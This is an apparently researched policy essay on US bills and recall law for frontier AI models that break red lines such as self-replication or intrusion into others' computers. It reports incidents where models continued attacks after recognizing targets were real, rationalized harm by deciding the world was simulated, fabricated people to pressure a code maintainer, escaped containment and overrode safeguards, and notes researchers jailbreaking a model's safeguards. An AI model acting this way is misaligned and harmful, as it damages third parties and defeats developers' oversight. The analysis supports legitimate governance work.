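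Three versions of Claude reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It recognized that the system was real in all four runs, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

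Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how Claude reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing one.

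In a different kind of incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm. A ban that covered only successful break-ins might not apply to this attempt, even though the attempt involved more deception than some of the successful ones.

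Meta's case is less well documented. In early August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another company after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a report by the news site The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's systems. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped the test environment.

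Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. She asked how Meta tests whether its models will copy their weights or resist shutdown, and what those tests had found for the model involved. OpenAI's models succeeded in getting onto the internet by their own efforts, while Anthropic's and Meta's models had a connection that people had left open by mistake. In her letter, Blunt Rochester treats all three incidents as successful efforts by models to get onto the internet.

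### What testing can prove

No number of clean test runs can show that a system will never cross a red line, although a single break-in shows that it has. Anthropic's search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that examined 10,000 runs would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding none. This calculation assumes that the break-ins were spread evenly, but four of the six came from the same exercise. A developer that left that exercise out of its sample could easily have concluded that its models did not break into real systems.

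The rate also depends heavily on the test. In AISI's experiment, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%). AISI counted a wider range of misconduct than Anthropic did, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

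A regulator would therefore have to decide which version of a system to test. Testing the product as customers receive it seems fairer to the developer, but the developer could pass that test and still run the same model internally without the safeguards, as OpenAI did in July.

A model may also pass a safety test because the test is poor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps needed for self-replication. Pan and colleagues then tested models that ranked lower on public benchmarks, using a program that prompted the models to plan further ahead, and observed complete self-replication. They did not test the models that the two companies had evaluated, so their findings did not directly disprove the companies' results, but gave good reason to doubt them.

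A summary rating is even less informative. On July 9, Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1's "loss of control" capabilities "moderate or lower". Less than a month later, Meta disclosed the break-in. If The Information identified the model correctly, the rating did not rule out break-ins to other companies' computers, though it may still have been right by Meta's own criteria.

Simulations avoid the danger of testing on the live internet, but a model may behave differently if it thinks a situation is fake. Mythos 5 concluded it was in a simulation and therefore did something it had called unacceptable in the real world. A model might also behave better in a test than in real use if it suspects someone is checking.

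Simulations are more useful for comparing models. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic says that none of the publicly available Claude models it tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training makes break-ins more likely, but weak evidence that the public models comply with a red line, because Claude models had already broken into real companies.

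A developer could instead try to prove that a system has no opportunity to break the rule. For self-replication, it could keep the weights where the model's agents cannot reach them. This is probably the best evidence for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. However, it depends on the security of those servers, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot make this argument, because users can run an agent on the same computer as the weights. The argument also would not work well for break-ins, because customers want agents that can use the internet and run code.

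If Russell's proposal required developers to prove before release that a violation would never happen, the evidence from 2026 suggests that no developer of a leading general-purpose model could comply. His rule that a system be withdrawn after a violation would also apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents running on it executed code on Hugging Face's servers and read private data there. OpenAI wrote that the incident did not affect the availability of its products.

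OpenAI could reply that the version it sells has safeguards that the tested version lacked, so a regulator that accepted a low failure rate might let the product stay on sale. But even a 100-fold reduction does not show that the violation will never happen again, which was Russell's condition for a return to the market. His rule would keep the product off the market, and his "so be it" to the Senate suggests that he would accept that.

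## Bills that require testing or disclosure

In September 2023, about six weeks after Russell testified at a hearing they led, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which was a short outline for legislation and not a bill. It proposed licensing instead of a list of forbidden behaviors. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting harmful incidents.

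Because a licensing body can refuse licenses, the framework could have kept a model off the market. But the senators did not specify what a model would have to do for its developer to lose the license, or whether the developer would then have to withdraw models it had already released.

In April 2024, another group of senators, led by Mitt Romney of Utah and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, proposed requiring a license for each frontier model. An agency would check the model's safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats before release, and might license a riskier model only for vetted customers. In December 2024, the group introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before deployment. The office could apparently have blocked a model with inadequate safeguards,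 but it would have focused mainly on the help a model might give to people planning an attack. It would have considered a model's ability to copy itself only if the copying raised one of the four threats. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### A duty to take part in testing

Hawley and Blumenthal dropped licensing from their next proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing the most advanced AI systems, partly in classified settings. Red teams (testers who act as attackers) would try to defeat each system's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those the department expects in the real world.

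The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A company becomes subject to the bill as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of that size. It must then take part in the program and, on request, give the department any material needed for testing, which may include source code, training data and the model's weights.

The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying a covered system without meeting these duties. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing a model's weights for download. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

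The bill does not make a system's release depend on its test results, as a licensing system would. It sets no minimum score and gives the department no power to reject a system. After the tests, the company receives a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers identified. The department also develops "recommended containment protocols", but the bill does not require the company to follow them.

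S. 2938 would ban a company from selling a model only if the company refused to take part in government testing or supply material for it. A company that cooperated could release a model the day after testing, even if the model had copied itself to an outside server in every test. The company might not even have to wait for the tests to finish, because the ban doesn't depend on their completion. Russell, by contrast, wanted a company to lose its product because of what the product did.

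The bill mentions self-replication once, in its requirements for a plan for permanent federal oversight that the Energy Secretary must send Congress within 360 days of enactment. The plan must summarize what the tests found about behaviors "such as weaponization potential, self-replication capabilities, scheming behaviors" and automated AI development. Because it refers to "capabilities", this requirement is closer to the test that Altman suggested than to Russell's red line. The list does not mention breaking into other computers, although the testers could presumably study that as a form of weaponization.

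The plan must also recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test data. The program could lead to a red line only if the department recommended one and Congress then passed a second law. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it could base its first plan on at most 270 days of testing. It would update the plan every year until the program expired after seven years.

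The bill would require the department to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including nationalizing AI companies. It would still let companies sell a model that had failed every test.

### What counts as losing control

The bill's definitions cover far more than Russell's list. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from rules, changes its rules or safety constraints without authorization, operates beyond the intended scope, pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The definition also covers other unpredictable behavior that is harmful to humanity.

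Only the definition's catch-all clause mentions harm. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator told it to write 200 has created a loss-of-control scenario, because it behaved contrary to its instructions. The definition would be useless as the trigger for a recall, since every language model on the market would meet it within hours. Its breadth matters less in a testing program, where the department can record a trivial failure and take no further action.

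The breadth also means that testers would not need a separate definition of self-replication, because an agent that sent its weights to an outside server without permission would almost certainly be operating beyond its intended scope. The same clause would cover Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company during an exercise about a fictional one, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models.

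"Scheming behavior" is narrower. It means that a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The agent that invented people in the British government's experiment was deceiving an outsider, so its behavior might not count as scheming under the bill.

Both terms fall under a broader one, "adverse AI incident", which also includes threats to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of healthy labor markets. In other bills, a term like this triggers a report or a government order, but in S. 2938 it only defines what the testers measure. If a company's deployed model broke into a hospital's computer systems, the company would not have to report it under the bill unless the department asked.

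### Models below the threshold

The bill would not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company trained most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms have let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a threshold that seemed to identify the most dangerous systems in 2023 now misses some of the best ones.

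The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing another bill. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. The department would therefore need a company's own records to know whether the law applied, but only companies above the threshold would have to supply them.

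### Research on self-replication

*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, describes his bill to fund research grants and set up a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The program would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits.

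Sherman argues that AI companies have no financial interest in this research, so government must pay for it. He consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Sherman did not propose a halt. He recalled that a 2023 call for a six-month pause had failed and thought a future pause unlikely.

Sherman's claim that "virtually nothing" is being done about catastrophic risks is overstated, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested their models for the steps of self-replication. The listed research subjects also differ in how easily they can be tested. A researcher can check whether a working copy exists on another computer, but there is no agreed test for ambition or self-awareness. Still, Sherman's bill addresses prevention more directly than S. 2938, because its purpose includes stopping self-replication,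 while S. 2938 only requires a report on it.

In June 2026, Sherman offered a weaker version for the annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a single sentence expressing the "sense of Congress" that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research to control the same four tendencies. A sense of Congress states an opinion and has no legal force, so the amendment would not have required or funded the research even if it had become law.

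### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would regulate frontier companies more directly. According to LawAI, a legal research organization, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its cyber capabilities motivated her to join.

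The draft's main idea, that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks, came from the states. A framework is a company's own account of how it will measure and reduce catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this idea across laws and bills in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

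The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases, and turned the parts about frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as S. 2938, but counts later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications as well as the original training run. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The smaller Claude models that Kaplan described would probably stay outside the law unless Congress amended it.

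The bill divides developers into three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower tiers. The dollar thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Developer | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents |
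| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organization for continuing assessment of its safety measures |

In a release, the Office of Rep. Obernolte presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. But a company counts as large only if it meets both the spending and revenue tests. A startup with no customers could spend several billion dollars of investors' money on a frontier model and not have to write a framework or hire an auditor.

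### A company's own red lines

The company decides in its framework what level of risk is too high, subject to minimum requirements the Under Secretary would set. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights from unauthorized transfer, and responds to incidents. The bill does not list self-replication among the subjects a framework must cover.

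However, a company must comply with whatever it has published. If its framework promised not to release a model that had copied itself without authorization, breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company could thus make Russell's red line legally binding on itself. But it could later change the framework, since the bill requires only that it publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change.

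The yearly audit would check whether a large developer has followed its framework. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, or IVO, to judge whether the framework and other safety measures are good enough. The Commerce Department would license IVOs and could revoke an IVO's license if its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence from the industry. An IVO would report at least every six months and could recommend changes.

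An IVO judges safety measures acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Russell's red lines do not allow benefits to be weighed against risk. He would withdraw a model that copied itself even if it might help cure many diseases, whereas an IVO could decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

If an IVO finds a serious weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The IVO then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough, and the developer must include the opinion in a report to the government. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to respond but not for leaving the weakness in place, though the Commerce Department's regulations could specify when corrective action is mandatory.

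Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the bill lets AI companies perform the cost-benefit analysis before releasing a high-risk model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. The IVO partly addresses this objection, but only for very large developers, and they can release a model without its approval.

### Reporting an incident

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three are unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit deception.

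The weights clause does not specify who must exfiltrate the weights, so a model that sent its own weights to an outside server, the kind of copying that worried Russell, would probably trigger a report. An agent can also break into another company's computers without moving its own weights. The developer would then have to report the break-in only if it amounted to loss of control, which the bill does not define, or one of the other listed incidents.

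A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The June draft allowed 15 days for an ordinary report.

This difference could have mattered in the OpenAI case. On July 4, 2026, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If that counted as a loss of control, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 7. That was the day before agents got back on the internet and about three days before they found the access tokens for Hugging Face. Under the June draft, the report would have been due on July 19, after the break-in had ended.

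But the July bill may not have required that report. The June draft also counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, which would seem to cover agents seizing a server meant to contain them. The sponsors dropped that clause when they shortened the deadline. OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the models because it was able to take the server offline and rebuild it.

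A report would not by itself stop the tests. The Under Secretary would have to review each report and could order a very large developer to undergo a new assessment. The reports would stay confidential, and Congress and the president would receive anonymized summaries once a year. The maximum penalty for a false or late report would be $1 million a day, which is the minimum under the Risk Evaluation Act.

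### Power to suspend a model

One section of the FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft's table of contents lists no equivalent section. Another House bill, H.R. 9917, also deals with emergency shutdown.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model that copied itself or broke into a computer system would not meet the definition unless this created a risk of harm on that scale.

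The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue the order first. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

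The FRONTIER Act requires the government to keep proving that the model is dangerous, whereas Russell would have required the company to prove that its model would never break the rule again. If the evidence were inconclusive, the model would return to the market under the FRONTIER Act but not under Russell's rule.

The Hugging Face break-in would have been a difficult case because it caused no known deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could still have argued that models able to escape a test and take over another company's servers posed a material risk of much greater harm. Courts could have reviewed a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and would have overturned a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary could probably have stopped the research model for several weeks, but would have had no duty to do so.

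An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model and ran it independently could probably keep using it, so suspending a release would not amount to a recall.

The section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. In its commentary on the June draft, LawAI had argued that using legally questionable powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, was a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. The new section would give companies a hearing and access to the courts, but would remove any broader power that a future president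 might want to use.

### What states could still do

The two versions differ on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use and deploy AI. The July bill would override fewer laws, but ARI complained that it has no expiration date.

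The bill would forbid states to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the use of AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that violated the reporting rules.

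A state ban on self-replication would seem to survive, because it forbids a behavior rather than regulating disclosure, auditing or reporting. A state could therefore also enact something like Russell's rule on withdrawal after a violation. But it could not require developers to have an outside body certify compliance before release if the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk. The June draft was riskier for a self-replication ban, because forbidding a model to copy itself arguably regulates how companies develop models.

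The details of the June draft mattered a great deal to the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft appeared soon after Illinois legislators passed their frontier safety bill. A federal law would have superseded the state's rules when companies had barely begun to apply them.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. The official text is dated July 22, one day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the sponsors had probably written most of it before they knew of the break-in. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, pushed for language on containing models and for a committee vote in September. LegiScan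 still showed no action after the referral that month. Trahan proposed a revision in November, but the text that the House referred to committee as H.R. 9925 is the July version.

### Whether evidence has to come first

The stated purpose of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is to give Congress data from the testing program so that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". There is a good argument for gathering evidence first. A legislator who bans a behavior without knowing how often it happens, or which tests predict it, may choose a rule that no useful product can meet, or one that every product can meet by gaming the test. Bengio gave the Senate a similar warning in 2023.

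The critics' best answer is that some decisions do not need more data. For example, lawmakers can ban AI agents from breaking into hospitals without knowing how often it happens. The draft Great American AI Act would have gathered a great deal of information, but a safety group quoted by Roll Call in June complained that it did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Gathering information also takes time, during which companies release stronger models.

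Congress could learn more from testing models for self-replication than for break-ins. By August 2026, three companies had admitted that their models had entered other organizations' computers, so Congress did not need a testing program to learn that this could happen. The evidence of self-replication came mostly from experiments in which researchers had asked the model to copy itself or had built a scenario around a shutdown. Government testers with access to the strongest models and their weights could learn much more about whether agents copy themselves unprompted.

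The case for mandatory reporting is stronger than the case for mandatory testing, because the public evidence on break-ins depended on companies choosing to look for them and publish what they found. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its old test runs. A reporting law would have required Anthropic to disclose the incidents once it found them, though not to search for them.

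None of this explains why a bad result should have no consequences. Hawley and Blumenthal could have kept their whole testing program and added one sentence barring the release of any model that copied itself without authorization during the tests until its developer found and fixed the cause. The department would still have gathered its data, and Congress could have relaxed the rule if the data showed that it blocked harmless products.

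## How an AI model could be recalled

A ban on releasing models that fail their tests would not affect models already in use. Russell wanted rule-breaking models withdrawn from the market, but he did not describe the procedure. American law already has recall procedures for cars, household goods and medical devices, and Congress could copy many of their steps. These would work fairly well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but badly for an open-weight model, because nobody can retrieve every downloaded copy.

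### Recalls in existing law

A carmaker that learns of a safety defect must report it and recall the cars, but the government can also force a recall. Under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the Secretary of Transportation makes an initial decision, after testing, inspection, investigation or research, that a car has a safety-related defect or doesn't comply with a federal safety standard. The Secretary must then notify the manufacturer immediately.

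The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. Under the next part of the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the Secretary may make a final decision only after hearing these arguments. If the manufacturer loses, the Secretary must order it to notify owners, purchasers and dealers, and it must fix the cars free of charge. The manufacturer can fight the order in court, but owners may receive a provisional notice before the case ends. OpenJurist's *49 USC 30121* describes this notice, which explains the risk and warns owners that the free repair depends on the court's decision.

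The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has to hold an administrative hearing before it can order a recall of household goods, and the company can challenge the order afterward, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. Once the Commission finds a "substantial product hazard", it can order the company to notify the public and stop distributing the product, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. It can also require repairs, replacements or refunds, as Mondaq's *Bill That Would Have Given CPSC Fast Lane for Ordering Recalls* explains. In an emergency, a federal court can order the recall, but only if there is an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury", according to GovInfo's text of that provision.

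Under the law on medical devices, the hearing comes later. If the Food and Drug Administration finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm, it must order the company to stop distributing the device at once and tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can get a hearing within ten days, and the agency can extend the order to a recall only after that. The recall cannot require individuals to give up their devices, or hospitals to give up a device if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it there.

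A model that copied itself to an outside server might not meet any test based on injury, because the copy could sit there without harming anyone. The rule on car safety standards suits Russell's proposal better, because if a regulator issued the ban on unauthorized copying as a safety standard, it would have to prove only that the model had broken the standard. Car law also lets a manufacturer ask for an exemption when a violation is inconsequential to safety. An AI law could use the same exemption for trivial cases, such as a bug that starts one more sub-agent than the user allowed.

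### Withdrawing a hosted model

Suppose an agent running on a company's hosted model breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital or the company would probably notice first, so the regulator would depend on one of them to report it.

The recall procedure for medical devices would fit this case best, because the agent might break into more computers while lawyers prepared for a hearing. The regulator could order the company to suspend the model immediately, then hold the hearing within ten days. The company would close access on its own service and tell the cloud providers that resell the model to do the same. Because it has an account for each direct customer, it could notify them all the same day and refund any prepayments.

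A recall would most disrupt customers who had built the model into their own products or daily work. A regulator could reduce the disruption by letting a customer such as a hospital keep using the model for a few days while it switched to another one. That would be reasonable for a minor violation but dangerous if the model was still attacking other computers.

### The June 2026 export controls

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a hosted model, though it did not use a recall law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities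 and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Sources told the news site Axios that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

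Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm called it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person.

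It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Between 2009 and 2014, the department advised companies in three opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a model's weights the best fit for export law, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion, because the customer sees only the answer. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power.

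Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. Three days later, the department let roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again.

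The department skipped most of the steps in recall law. It did not tell Anthropic which standard the models had failed or give details of its concern, and it held no hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Anthropic's later tests found that eight other models, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. A hearing within ten days would have let both sides present their evidence while the models were still offline.

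Fable had not crossed any of Russell's red lines either. The Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards and asked it to find vulnerabilities, but the model had not copied itself or broken into another computer.

The withdrawal also hurt some of the people it should have protected. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, criticized the lack of warning or a transition period and noted that companies defending against cyberattacks had lost the models too. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, some allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so ordinary customers could switch to them. A smaller AI company with only one model might not have survived 18 days without it.

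The FRONTIER Act would prevent officials from using export controls this way if their reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. But they could argue, as they did in June, that they were worried about foreign military intelligence. A court would then have to decide whether this was really a separate reason.

### When a patched model can return

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model, so it seems to have repaired the product without retraining the model.

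Car recalls already work this way. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autopilot driver-assistance system and fixed them with a software update sent over the internet. Four months later, federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. A regulator would need the same power to check an AI company's repair, since a classifier that stops one technique may not stop the next.

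Lau and colleagues report that officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and the government settled for much less. The demand resembles Russell's condition that a company show its system will never break the rule again. The government dropped its demand in under three weeks, which suggests such a condition would be hard to maintain once a popular product was off the market.

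A recall order also has to define what the company must withdraw. If it lists only a product's name, the company could sell the same model under a new one. If it covers only the exact weights, a few minutes of extra training would produce a different file that behaves almost the same way. If it covers every model the company later develops from those weights, it might block the retrained version that fixes the problem.

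The best solution is probably to cover modified versions automatically but let the company sell one after showing that it has fixed the cause. Under the House text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), emergency orders would similarly cover modified versions by default. By default, they would cover a new model trained largely on the old one's outputs only if it was developed after the order, but the Commerce Secretary could add an earlier one by name.

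The Secretary would have to state in each order what would end it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. An order could apply only to versions that lacked a particular safeguard. In a case like Fable's, the Secretary could have suspended the version without the new classifier and allowed the version with it. But if a model had a tendency to break into computers, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's tests, a regulator should want evidence that the tendency itself was gone, because a classifier may not recognize every attack.

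### Orders to delete algorithms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy algorithms, which goes further than suspending products. In 2021, it accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled and had to delete the models it had built with users' photos. In a 2022 settlement, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

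These cases were about how the companies had obtained or kept their data, not whether their models were harmful. A model that hacked into a hospital's computers would not qualify for deletion on that ground if its developer had trained it lawfully.

The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to a recall for dangerous behavior. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters and that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the system's images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held the images or algorithms to delete them too.

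The FTC could try this approach with a company that kept selling a model that had broken into other computers. To call the practice unfair, the agency would have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will, so a new administration could now more quickly abandon such cases or bring many more.

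### Recalling a downloaded model

The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering it for download and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove it. This would reduce new downloads, but people who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it. Carmakers can find most owners through vehicle registration records, but no similar register exists for downloaded models. Even users who heard about the recall could ignore it.

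Russell proposed that each copy of a model register itself and contain code that a regulator could activate to shut it down. But a model's weights are a file of numbers, which cannot register or shut down anything. A separate program has to load and run the weights, so Russell's code would normally go in that program, and a user could run the weights with a different program that lacks the code.

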